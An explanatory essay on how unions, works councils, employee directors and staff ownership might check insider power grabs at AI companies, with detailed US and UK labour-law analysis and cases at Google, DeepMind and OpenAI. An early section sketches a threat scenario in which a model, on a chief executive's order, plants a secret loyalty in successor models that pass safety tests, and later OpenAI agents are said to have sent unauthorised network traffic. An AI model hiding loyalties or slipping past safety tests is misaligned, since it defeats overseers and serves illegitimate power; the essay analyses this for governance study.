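# Unions, codetermination and formal staff voice as checks inside AI companies

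## The ways staff can have a formal say in a company

Formal staff voice is any standing rule that entitles employees to information about company decisions, to a hearing before the company makes them, or to a vote or veto over them. The familiar forms are unions, works councils, staff seats on the board and employee ownership, which developed mostly to deal with pay, hours and layoffs. Some employees of AI companies now want rules of this kind to keep the company's leaders from misusing what it builds. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shares some of this worry. He told an interviewer that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power a few AI companies had gathered, "almost overnight, almost by accident", as Fortune (2026) reported.

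### Why leaders need their staff

Anthropic's model spec, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), notes that people who seize power illegitimately have historically needed many others to help them, including soldiers who follow orders, officials who implement policies and citizens who comply. When enough of them refuse, the attempt becomes difficult or impossible. (A model spec describes how a model should behave, and the developer trains the model on it.) Much the same holds inside an AI company, whose leaders cannot train, run or alter a large model by themselves. The research group Forethought judged in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that hiding an allegiance in a prominent model took so much technical work at the time that somebody would very probably notice.

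In an insider power grab, a company's leaders or a small group of its staff use its AI to gain power to which they have no legitimate claim. Companies and politicians seek power all the time, so the definition depends on what counts as legitimate. Anthropic tells Claude to consider whether the power comes from a fair process, such as winning an election or building a better product, whether courts, voters and the press can still check it, and whether the people involved act openly.

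One way such a power grab could happen, pieced together from scenarios in Forethought's report, begins with an AI company training a model to replace its senior engineers. Some of the engineers ask for the model to have ethical limits as well as legal ones, but management refuses because these would reduce productivity. After the model takes over the engineers' work, the chief executive orders it to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one particular person. No human sees the code for this because the model writes it. The new models pass their safety tests, train successors with the same loyalty, and end up in the army and the civil service, where they will follow the chief executive's orders over anybody else's.

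The engineers in this story are heard when the company sets the rules for the model, but they have no power to insist. By the time the chief executive gives the order that matters, they have no way of learning about it. In a simpler version, without any hidden loyalty, an executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use of the company's strongest model during internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it. Forethought thinks employees would find this hard to prevent even if they wanted to.

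Staff can refuse to take part in an abuse, or expose it, only if they know about it. They also need to act together, because one engineer's refusal achieves little if a colleague will do the job instead.

There is decent evidence that insiders are the people who expose wrongdoing. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that the whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault in at least 90% of cases. But the figure covers only reported wrongdoing, so it does not show how often insiders knew and kept quiet.

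The argument that staff can refuse depends on how few people can do their work. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist relays a technologist's guess that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and argues that losing such people could be fatal for an AI company. The venture capitalist also concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, that executives control the training budgets, and that other people replace those who resign. Staff also lose leverage as AI takes over research work.

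Employee opposition to military work at Google has had mixed results. The company did not renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, in 2019 after widespread opposition from employees. In 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 at OpenAI signed a letter against the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing, and over 600 at Google signed another against classified work. The journalist Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that both companies made classified deals with the Pentagon anyway. Petitions have no formal role in a company's decisions, so executives are free to ignore them.

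### Who decides in a company

In an ordinary American company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints a chief executive to run the business from day to day. Staff have no formal role in this structure unless the company gives them one. Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, puts the board in charge of the business and normally lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove any director, with or without cause. The board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its stockholders rather than for whichever group elected them.

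Directors also depend heavily on executives for information. Delaware's statute protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. The guide expects directors to read these reports critically and to monitor whether senior managers obey the law, but a board can hardly question a use of a model if nobody has told the board about it.

Super-voting shares, which carry several votes each, can undermine this arrangement. Suppose a founder owns a tenth of a company in shares with ten votes each, while everyone else's shares carry one vote. The founder then casts 100 votes for every 90 that the others cast, and can choose and remove the directors. If the founder is also the chief executive, the board has little real power to dismiss them. Germany allowed such shares again in 2024. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, notes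 that fear of losing control is among the main reasons founders give for keeping a company private.

A Delaware company's charter may let the holders of one class of shares elect their own directors, and may give those directors more votes than other board members. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. A company could issue such shares to its employees, though Delaware's corporation statute doesn't require it to.

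An American company has a single board, on which the chief executive often sits with outside directors. A large German company has two. The managing board runs the business, and the supervisory board appoints, monitors and dismisses the managing board but does not run the business itself. Employee representatives sit on the supervisory board, so they vote on who leads the company. Of the 52 jurisdictions the OECD compared, 24 have a one-board system, 7 have a two-board system, 18 let companies choose, and 3 offer several options including a hybrid.

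### Four levels of voice

Labour researchers rank staff participation by its intensity. ADAPT (2024), an Italian association for labour research, places information and consultation at the low end and codetermination at the high end, and the OECD lists the rights of workers' representatives in the same order. "Codetermination" means laws that give employees seats on the board, a works council with legal rights, or both. That lumps together powers which would matter very differently in a power grab, so a finer scale is useful:

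- Information: management must tell staff about a decision.
- Consultation: management must hear staff before it decides, and may then do as it likes.
- Consent or veto: management cannot act until a staff body agrees.
- Appointment and removal: staff help to choose the company's leaders, or can dismiss them.

European Union directives set minimum rights to information and consultation, as the European Parliament's *Workers’ right to information, consultation and participation* explains. The two stronger levels depend mostly on national law or on the company.

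The scale ranks legal strength, which is not quite the same as usefulness. A right to see every instruction that executives give to an internal model might protect better against a power grab than a veto over shift patterns. Even staff who can remove a chief executive need information to know whether they have a reason to do it.

Proposals for AI companies often list staff rights individually. A right to know belongs to the information level, and a right of veto belongs to the consent level. A right to refuse lets employees decline to work on something, and a right to disclose lets them report it outside the company. Refusal and disclosure fall outside the scale because management can still go ahead, but they work by making the decision harder or riskier to carry out.

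### Where each body stands

| Body | What it is | Usual level of voice |
|---|---|---|
| Ombudsperson | A neutral, confidential person outside the chain of command to whom staff can take concerns | Below consultation: a channel for concerns, with no power over decisions |
| Safety council | A committee inside the company that reviews the risks of its models and projects | Consultation, or a veto if its charter grants one |
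| Union | An organisation of employees that bargains with the employer on their behalf | Joint agreement on pay and conditions, often nothing on products |
| Works council | A body that all staff of a workplace elect, separate from the union | Information and consultation by law, sometimes consent |
| Employee director | A board member whom the staff choose, with the same legal duties as the other members | A vote on appointing and removing leaders, usually in a minority |
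| Employee ownership | Staff hold the company's shares, directly or through a trust | Appointment and removal, if the shares carry enough votes |

A union's position depends on recognition, which means the employer accepts, voluntarily or under legal compulsion, that the union bargains for a defined group of staff, called the bargaining unit. Recognition usually covers a narrow list of subjects. When Google's AI laboratory DeepMind turned down a request from unions in May 2026, it described the request as one for recognition "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The employees behind the request were concerned about military uses of their technology. A union can also strike to put pressure on any decision, but a strike gives it no say in the decision itself.

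Works councils are a form of what the OECD calls representative voice, where workers elect or appoint people to act for them. The OECD classes the regular staff meetings that many technology companies hold as direct voice. Representatives have legal protections that come with the post, including protection against retaliation and dismissal, which an engineer does not gain by speaking up at a company meeting.

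Employee ownership can give staff less power than it seems to. Staff at AI companies often hold shares or options, but a stake with few or no votes gives them a financial interest in the company's success and hardly any say in how its leaders behave.

### Five questions for every case

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control over advanced AI as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or constrain the action while that can still change the outcome. People with this capacity need information, authority, independence and time. The paper is mainly about named decision-makers and outside supervisors, and it admits that theory cannot establish that its measures would work. Still, the requirements carry over well to staff bodies, and they lie behind most of the questions that each later case has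 to answer:

1. Does the body learn of the decision in time?
2. Can it stop or delay it?
3. May it speak outside the company?
4. Are its members' pay and posts safe from the executives?
5. Do its members want what the public needs, or mainly what staff need?

Learning of a decision "in time" means learning of it early, because many catastrophic risks could emerge long before a model reaches the public, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out. A body that reviews only product launches would miss these risks. Similarly, under a 1977 recommendation in *Worker Participation in Health and Safety Matters*, from the United Nations' labour agency, the ILO, employers should inform and consult workers' representatives in advance about decisions that may harm workers' health. Even staff with good access to information may not understand it quickly. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues,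 OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

The paper does not count a right to recommend a halt as a power to stop a decision, and it calls a stopping power that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". It gives the example of the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023. A power to delay a decision also deserves some credit, since a few weeks may be enough for directors or a court to step in.

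A staff body that cannot stop a decision can only report it to someone who can. Companies have made this financially risky. According to a forum post cited by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, OpenAI's exit agreements barred more than 500 former employees from criticising the company for life, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that existing whistleblower protections were generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, although private companies build most of the large models. Executives fairly object that staff could give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, as Transformer reports. A rule that permits disclosure to a regulator or a court, but not to the press, meets much of that objection.

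People who scrutinise a company need secure pay and jobs because the company is usually their employer. Rosenbacke and colleagues want challenges to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through. They suggest asking who can fire any given supervisor and who pays that supervisor's pension. According to Lovely, Google fired 50 employees in 2024 who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. Job security would solve only part of the problem for AI researchers, whose wealth may be largely in their employer's shares.

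The Brookings essay argues that employees have less incentive than leaders to maximise the company's stock value and may be readier to make sacrifices for their values. Events at OpenAI in November 2023 do not fit this argument well. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within days 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned, and this was probably the most effective collective action that staff at an AI company have ever taken. They used it against the board, the one body with the legal power to dismiss the chief executive.

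The employees may well have believed that the board was wrong, since it had not clearly explained its reasons. But they were also in the middle of selling shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, Shontell (2023) described that deal as good as dead without Altman, and understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the letter. Outsiders cannot tell how much the money mattered, or whether the same people would have backed the board if it had shown them evidence of an abuse.

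## The Alphabet Workers Union and organizing under American labor law

The OpenAI staff who signed the letter that brought Altman back had no lasting organisation. Some Google employees had set out to build one almost three years earlier. In January 2021 they announced the Alphabet Workers Union, named after Google's parent company, as part of the Communications Workers of America, a large union that began among telephone workers. The new union followed several years of protest at Google over Project Maven, the company's handling of sexual harassment and the departure of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who said that Google had fired her.

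Most American unions aim for a contract. They ask the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labor law in private companies, to hold an election. A union that wins becomes the certified bargaining agent for everyone in the bargaining unit, members or not.

The Alphabet Workers Union never sought such an election across Alphabet. It launched with a little over 200 members in a company of more than 130,000 employees, so it would have lost. Certification would also have divided the workers it wanted to organise together, because the union is open to temporary staff and contractors as well as Alphabet's own employees, and workers employed by an outside firm normally have to organise against that firm. The founders also wanted a say in the ethics of Google's products, which certification does little to provide.

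Google has no duty to negotiate with the union. Members pay about 1% of their earnings in dues and get support from organisers, lawyers and some colleagues. The union had about 1,400 members by 2023. Alphabet now employs around 190,000 people, so even if membership has doubled since then, it is below 2% of the workforce.

Lovely notes that large technology companies have mostly kept unions out with generous pay and benefits. Some workers who would not organise over pay now do so over politics. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes a Google product manager, Joshua Carroll, who kept politics out of the office until the war in Gaza and then began organising through another group, the Tech Workers Coalition.

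The union's clearest successes have been with contractors. In 2021 it filed a complaint for Shannon Wait, a data centre worker in South Carolina whose employer had suspended her after she discussed pay and working conditions, and the case was settled within weeks. In 2022 a small group of Google Fiber contractors in Kansas City voted nine to one to join. Among Google's own staff, the union circulated a petition in January 2025 for voluntary buyouts before any compulsory layoffs. One large division offered buyouts that month, though Google may have planned them anyway. The union has had no comparable success in influencing what Google builds or whom it sells to, and it did not prevent the company's 2026 deal with the Pentagon for classified work.

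### The YouTube Music contractors

The union's best-known election involved a team of contractors in Austin, Texas, who worked on YouTube Music for Google but were paid by Cognizant, an outsourcing company. In April 2023 they voted 41 to 0 to join the union. An NLRB official had already found that Google and Cognizant were joint employers, meaning that both controlled the workers' conditions closely enough to have a duty to bargain with them. Even after the vote, Google denied that it was their employer and refused to bargain.

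In January 2024 the NLRB found the refusal unlawful. Cognizant laid the team off the next month, when its contract with Google expired. The news came while one of the workers was asking Austin's city council for support. In early 2025 a federal appeals court held that the end of the contract had made the case moot.

The contractors' unanimous vote and a favourable ruling led to no bargaining with Google. They had less security than most AI researchers do, because Google could let their whole team go by not renewing a contract. But other workers would face much the same timetable. The NLRB's decision came more than eight months after the vote, and the NLRB cannot enforce its own orders without going to court, so an insider power grab could be over before an order was enforced.

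### Protected joint action

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together, whether or not they have a union. Section 7 gives them the right to organise, to bargain collectively and to engage in other "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer had to take back seven machinists who had no union and had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop.

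An uncertified union relies on the protection of section 7. If Google fires members for organising, the NLRB can order the company to reinstate them with back pay but cannot fine it. An engineer who objects alone, and only on their own behalf, generally falls outside section 7.

The Act also does little to protect staff who respond to an abuse in the most obvious way, by refusing to work on it. Suppose ten engineers suspect that a training run will give a model a secret loyalty. If they refuse only that project while staying on the job and drawing their salaries, the NLRB would probably treat this as a partial strike. Section 7 does not cover partial strikes, so the company could fire them. A full walkout is safer if it concerns their own working conditions, but the company may still permanently replace people who strike over economic demands. American law therefore gives AI staff no general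 right to refuse work, and those who want one would have to win it in a contract.

### Certification and the people it leaves out

To make an employer negotiate a contract, a union first defines a bargaining unit of employees with enough in common and collects signatures from at least 30% of them. The NLRB then checks the unit and holds a secret ballot. If a majority of the votes cast favor the union, the employer must bargain with it in good faith over pay, hours and other conditions of employment, but doesn't have to agree to anything.

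The bargaining unit cannot include supervisors. The Act defines a supervisor as someone with authority to do any one of a dozen things, such as hiring, promoting, disciplining, assigning or directing other employees, if doing so requires independent judgment. Many senior researchers who lead teams would meet that definition. The Supreme Court's 1980 *Yeshiva* ruling applied a similar exclusion to "managerial" employees, who help make the employer's policy. An engineer who directs only AI agents presumably remains an ordinary employee, since the definition of a supervisor concerns authority over other people.

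This exclusion covers many of the people most likely to hear of an abuse early, and it denies them protection under section 7. *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) reports that about a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter to the US government in July 2026. *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (WFTV, 2026) reports that the letter called for a more cautious approach to AI development and that its supporters included vice presidents at Meta and Google. A vice president is almost certainly a supervisor, so the Act would not have protected one whom Google or Meta fired for signing.

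### What an employer must bargain over

In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court set out which decisions a company may make without bargaining with its employees' union. First National cleaned and maintained a nursing home in Brooklyn for a weekly fee. After a dispute over the fee, it ended the contract, dismissed its 35 employees there, and declined to discuss this with the union they had recently elected.

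The Court held that the company had no duty to bargain over the decision to close part of its business for purely economic reasons. It did have to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay. The Court weighed the potential benefit of bargaining for labor relations against the burden on the business. It saw even less reason to require bargaining over advertising, financing and product design, because these decisions affect jobs only indirectly.

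An AI company's choice of what to train its model to do is a product design decision, and the same reasoning covers a decision to sell the model to an army. A certified union could raise either subject, but the company could refuse to discuss it, and the union could not lawfully hold up a contract over it. An executive who ordered staff to train a secret loyalty into the model would face much more serious problems outside labour law, but labour law would not require the executive to tell the union or wait for its answer.

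A union's right to information is limited in the same way. An employer must give a certified union the information it needs to bargain over pay and conditions. That could include how the company uses AI to monitor or replace its staff, but would rarely include the instructions that executives give to an internal model, which staff would need to see. On the scale of staff voice, American certification therefore provides joint agreement on a narrow set of subjects and no right to information on the rest.

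A union could address some of this indirectly. Rules about discipline are conditions of employment, so a union might insist on bargaining over a clause that protects people who decline certain projects or who report a danger to a regulator. The company would probably reply that such a clause is a disguised attempt to control its products. The union's argument is untested at AI companies, and it seems more likely to win workers protection from punishment than the power to stop a project. Unions also usually promise not to strike while a contract is in force, so workers would typically give up that option.

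### Speaking to the public

Staff who can't stop a decision may still want to make it public, and Section 7 sometimes protects them when they do. Eastex, a paper company in Texas, stopped its employees from handing out a union newsletter in non-working areas of its plant. The newsletter urged them to oppose a state "right-to-work" measure, which would have weakened unions, and criticised the president's veto of a higher minimum wage. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that Section 7 protects employees who try to improve their position through politics as well as through their employer. It added that the connection between political activity and their interests as employees can be too weak for the protection to apply.

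Many of AI staff's concerns fall near that limit. The Alphabet Workers Union and several other groups signed Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands*, which asks Congress to ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Most of the people such a ban would protect are not technology workers. But the signatories also object to their own labour being used for these purposes, which gives them an argument under *Eastex*, though not a certain one. Workers would have a much stronger claim to protection for a letter about AI replacing them.

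Employees who criticise their employer's product take a further risk. During a dispute over a new contract, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes and did not mention the dispute. The station fired ten of them. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissals in 1953, in a case usually called *Jefferson Standard* after the station's owner, ruling that disloyalty to an employer is a proper cause for dismissal. Under later rulings, employees may criticise a product in public if they make the link to a labour dispute clear and are not reckless or maliciously false. Even then they may lose protection, as in 2017, when a federal appeals court allowed a sandwich chain's franchisee to fire workers who had campaigned for paid sick leave with posters suggesting that sick employees were making customers' food.

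Warnings about an unsafe model can resemble the Charlotte leaflets. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and that several colleagues who still worked there endorsed the concerns. If Anthropic had wanted to fire those colleagues, it could have argued that they had disparaged its product without any dispute over working conditions. Whistleblower laws might have protected them, but section 7 is a weak basis for defending this kind of disclosure. An employee can follow a lawyer's advice and tie the warning to pay or workload, but that may make it less convincing to the public.

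### Staff councils that the employer creates

An AI company that set up an elected council to give its staff a voice could break the law. In the 1930s many employers ran compliant "company unions" to keep independent ones out. Congress responded with section 8(a)(2), which forbids an employer to dominate or financially support a labour organisation. The term covers any committee in which employees participate and which exists at least partly to deal with the employer about grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work.

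Employees at Electromation, a maker of electrical parts in Indiana, complained about changes to their pay and attendance bonuses. The company responded by setting up committees of employees and managers to propose solutions on issues such as absenteeism, pay and smoking. The company chose the subjects and paid members for their time. In 1992 the NLRB found that the committees were labour organisations under the company's control and ordered it to disband them.

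A German-style works council that an American employer designed and paid for would very likely fail this test, because it would discuss working conditions with management. A safety council is more likely to pass if it sticks to the risks of models. It could fail if it takes up retaliation against staff, the right to refuse an assignment or the workload of a safety team, since these are working conditions. A council on AI misuse would soon face such questions.

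The NLRB has also been more lenient toward employee committees that make decisions than toward those that only give advice. In *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001), it approved committees at a can factory that could, among other things, stop a production line. It reasoned that the committees exercised management's own authority and so were not "dealing with" management. A safety council with a true veto over deployments might therefore be easier to defend than one that makes proposals for executives to accept or reject. But vetoing the deployment of a model is very different from stopping a production line at a can factory, and council members with that much authority might count as managers and lose their own legal protection.

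### The labor board in 2026

These rights depend on the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). President Trump dismissed one of its Democratic members in 2025, which left too few members to decide cases, and hundreds of cases waited for nearly a year. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed two of his nominees, giving Republicans the three votes that the board traditionally requires to overrule its own precedents (Wiessner, 2026, *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control*). Companies including Amazon and SpaceX are asking the courts to declare the board's procedure unconstitutional.

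Later that month the NLRB's general counsel, who acts as its prosecutor, published a list of precedents she wants the board to revisit (Law360, *NLRB Top Cop Announces 13 Precedents She Hopes To Shift*). In September the board made its first reversal, withdrawing tests that had given employees some leeway for outbursts during protected activity (Law360, *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*). An engineer who loses their temper with an executive during a protest now runs a greater risk of discipline. Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions* pointed out that the ruling's procedural basis leaves some doubt about the board's view.

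Two other changes affect AI companies more directly. Wiessner reports that the board has revived a rule from Trump's first term that makes it harder to hold a company liable as a joint employer. This may matter less than it seems for contractors like the YouTube Music team, because the same strict rule was in force in 2023 when they established that Google was their joint employer. The board has also given up a SpaceX case to another federal labour agency. SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, and it is unclear which agency's rules would apply to xAI's staff.

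Some unions now avoid the NLRB even when they are winning. In September 2026, a regional official ruled that 436 residential assistants at Stanford University were employees and could vote on a union. According to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*, the assistants withdrew their petition on the eve of the election because they feared that the university's appeal would let the board overturn the 2016 precedent that gives student workers these rights nationwide. AI researchers could face the same problem, because a case about whether senior researchers are supervisors would let the current board widen the supervisor exclusion for the whole industry.

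### Researchers who organise without certification

Understandably, researchers who began to organise in 2026 have mostly not sought certification. One such effort is the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Like the Alphabet Workers Union, it can rely on section 7 when its members act together over their working conditions, but no employer has to bargain with it.

Researchers worried about AI could also quit. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes a strategy centred on calls to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", but supports advocacy for a global pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that staff who quit and raise the alarm clearly have an effect. A union lets researchers stay and press their employer together. Those with scarce skills may need little legal protection to do this, because American labour law mainly compensates for the weakness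 of workers whom a company can replace. A company that fires a leading researcher loses that person to a competitor, which may deter it more than an order for back pay years later.

Researchers' recent influence on company policy gives the argument some support. According to Curi, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. The company also moved from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, backing a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a California bill for independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped bring this about, and a source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. An OpenAI investor said that chief executives must take safety seriously and embrace regulation to keep their best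 researchers.

It's hard to know how much of this the researchers caused. OpenAI's spokesperson said the progress of its own technology drives its policy. People close to the companies said executives were also responding to a political backlash and wanted to shape regulation, since some looked inevitable. The people who credit the researchers include the researchers themselves, and the administration's source had a reason to portray OpenAI as weak. The best guess is probably that staff pressure helped persuade executives to make choices that were already becoming attractive. OpenAI also showed that its tolerance has limits when it dismissed three employees in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

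These successes also concerned public matters, since everyone at OpenAI could read about the donation and the bills. Researchers' scarcity does not give them the right to see what an executive asks an internal model to do, so it would help them only after someone had found out about the request.

Scarcity also does not extend to most of the staff. In *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (Blanc, 2026), JS Tan, a technology worker and organiser, says that ordinary technology workers lost much of their individual bargaining power from 2022. Interest rates rose, and employers set out to curb unrest among their staff, with layoffs that targeted AI ethics and content moderation teams, among others. Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) describes how AI has weakened their position further. The person who notices a strange instruction in a log could easily be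 a security engineer or a contractor, who would need the legal protection that a star researcher can do without.

### Unvested shares and mixed motives

Even star researchers have a lot to lose by resigning or being dismissed. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them gradually by staying. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $4 million that vest in equal parts over four years. Leaving after the first year costs the researcher $3 million, and more if the price has risen. A threat of mass resignation is only as credible as the signatories' willingness to give up such sums. At OpenAI in 2023, Microsoft's offer of jobs greatly reduced what staff would lose by carrying out the threat. Some of the most sought-after researchers have negotiated favourable vesting schedules, Curi notes, but most of their colleagues have not.

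Formal bargaining could do more about this than scarcity can. The NLRB has treated employee stock plans as a form of pay since the 1950s, so an employer must bargain over them. A certified union could demand that staff keep their unvested shares if the company dismisses them for refusing an assignment or reporting an abuse. The company would keep the same control over its products, but staff would lose much less money by refusing.

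A union would only ask for this if enough of its members cared, and commenters on two Effective Altruism Forum posts doubt that they would. One commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* questions whether workers care as much about safety as management does. Another, on *Unions for AI safety?*, says that workers often act on dangers to themselves but much less often on harms such as pollution that do not affect their work. The second commenter adds that if worried researchers move to the company they consider safest, fewer remain elsewhere to win a vote, and that employers who come to expect obstruction from safety-minded people may stop hiring them.

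These arguments come from strangers on a forum, and the evidence from the companies points both ways. A thousand people signed the July letter, which is a lot, but they are a small share of the combined workforce of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Signing a letter is also a smaller sacrifice than striking. Union ballots should give a better idea of how many employees are willing to act. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that one is due soon at Google DeepMind in London, where about 1,200 employees can vote.

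## Google DeepMind's London staff and the British route to union recognition

If the DeepMind staff win their ballot, they will have the first recognised union at a leading AI company. The campaign began in February 2025, when Alphabet dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons. Google had made the pledge in 2018 after protests over Project Maven. One employee told WIRED that staff used to make "a big deal about the principles, the red lines", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026).

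Employees who objected joined the Communication Workers Union (CWU), a British union with a branch for technology workers, which is separate from the American union of almost the same name. In April 2026 the CWU's members at DeepMind voted by 98% to ask Google for recognition, although the union's press release puts the vote in May. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) made clear that only union members took part, though some headlines described it as a vote by DeepMind's staff. DeepMind's spokesperson also said there had been "no vote to unionize". Nearly all the members who voted agreed, but the result gives little idea of how many colleagues would join them.

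At the end of April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified networks for "any lawful purpose". On 5 May the CWU and Unite, a large general union, wrote to management asking for recognition and gave it ten working days to answer. Google refused in a letter dated 19 May and announced the refusal the next day, but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The offer started a period of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could agree to extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

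The window would otherwise have closed in mid-June, so the talks probably continued well after that. They produced no agreement, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that can force an employer to recognise a union. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. On 1 December Steinhorn reported that the vote was coming soon but gave no date.

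Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) put the number at over 1,000. WIRED reported roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, and Steinhorn gave 1,200 for both the bargaining unit and the whole London office. The figures are consistent if about 200 people in London do other kinds of work and Steinhorn used the size of the office for the bargaining unit. The difference may also be due to rounding.

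### How the Central Arbitration Committee decides

A union that applies to the CAC must first show that at least 10% of the workers in its proposed bargaining unit are members. If the employer disputes the unit, the CAC decides who belongs in it. The CAC then usually orders a secret ballot, though it can skip it if more than half of the unit have already joined the union. The union wins with a simple majority of the votes cast.

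Recognition was considerably harder to win until 6 April 2026. A union had to show, typically with a petition, that most of the unit was likely to support recognition, and at least 40% of everyone in the unit also had to vote for it. The Employment Rights Act 2025 abolished both requirements, according to the government's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. Ministers may also lower the 10% membership requirement to as little as 2%, but Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) still listed that change as pending in August.

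In a unit of 1,200 people, the unions would need 120 members to apply, or 24 if ministers choose the lowest figure. Organisers told Steinhorn they hope more than half of the office will vote. If 601 people did, the unions would win with 301 votes, about a quarter of the unit. Under the old rule they would have needed 480, or four in every five votes cast. If only 200 people voted, 101 votes would now be enough.

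A narrow win on a low turnout would give the unions the same legal rights as a landslide but much less bargaining power, because Google would know that most of the staff had not voted and would probably not strike. If the unions lose, they normally have to wait three years before applying again for substantially the same unit.

Deciding who belongs in the unit could also take time. The CWU's technology branch is disputing the scope of a unit for British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) reports that the two sides could not agree about managers, and that the CAC scheduled a hearing for late October and expected to decide about three weeks later. Unlike American law, British law has no rule excluding supervisors. The CAC mainly asks whether a unit is compatible with effective management,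 so a British unit can include senior researchers who lead teams.

Easier rules do not guarantee that a union will win recognition. The CWU and Unite had already applied for recognition at Google UK, and the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) published the outcome in November 2025, but Google still recognised no union in Britain in May 2026. The CWU also applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the CAC's *Recognition Decision* (2026) rejected the application more than a year later.

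On 2 November Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, which represents many engineers and scientists, recruit in its British offices. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that a legal right of access for unions had come into force three days earlier, with fines of up to £500,000 for employers that keep refusing access. Prospect wants recognition too, and its stated aims concern pay, flexible working and how Google rolls out AI.

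Google might be able to block the DeepMind campaign's application for recognition by recognising another union first. In 2005 the Court of Appeal upheld a decision that journalists at the Mirror Group could not force recognition of their union, because the company had already recognised a rival with hardly any members among them. Since April 2026 an employer can no longer block an application by recognising a union that lacks independence, according to the government's *Trade union requirements*. Prospect is independent, so Google could still reach a blocking deal with it, though there is no evidence that Google plans to.

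### What the staff want and what Google must discuss

The campaign wants Google to restore its old commitment not to build weapons, other technology meant mainly to harm people, or surveillance that violates international norms. In practice, this includes no longer letting the American and Israeli militaries use Google's AI. Staff also want an independent ethics body (an earlier ethics board at DeepMind failed) and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. One researcher told Nolan that staff might also seek a place in reviews of ethics and deployments, "or even on the Alphabet board".

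Recognition through the CAC would give them none of this directly. If the two sides can't agree on how to bargain, the CAC imposes a procedure that a court can enforce, but it covers only pay, hours and holidays. Google would have to attend meetings on those subjects and consider the unions' proposals, but would not have to accept them. It could refuse to discuss military contracts or an ethics body.

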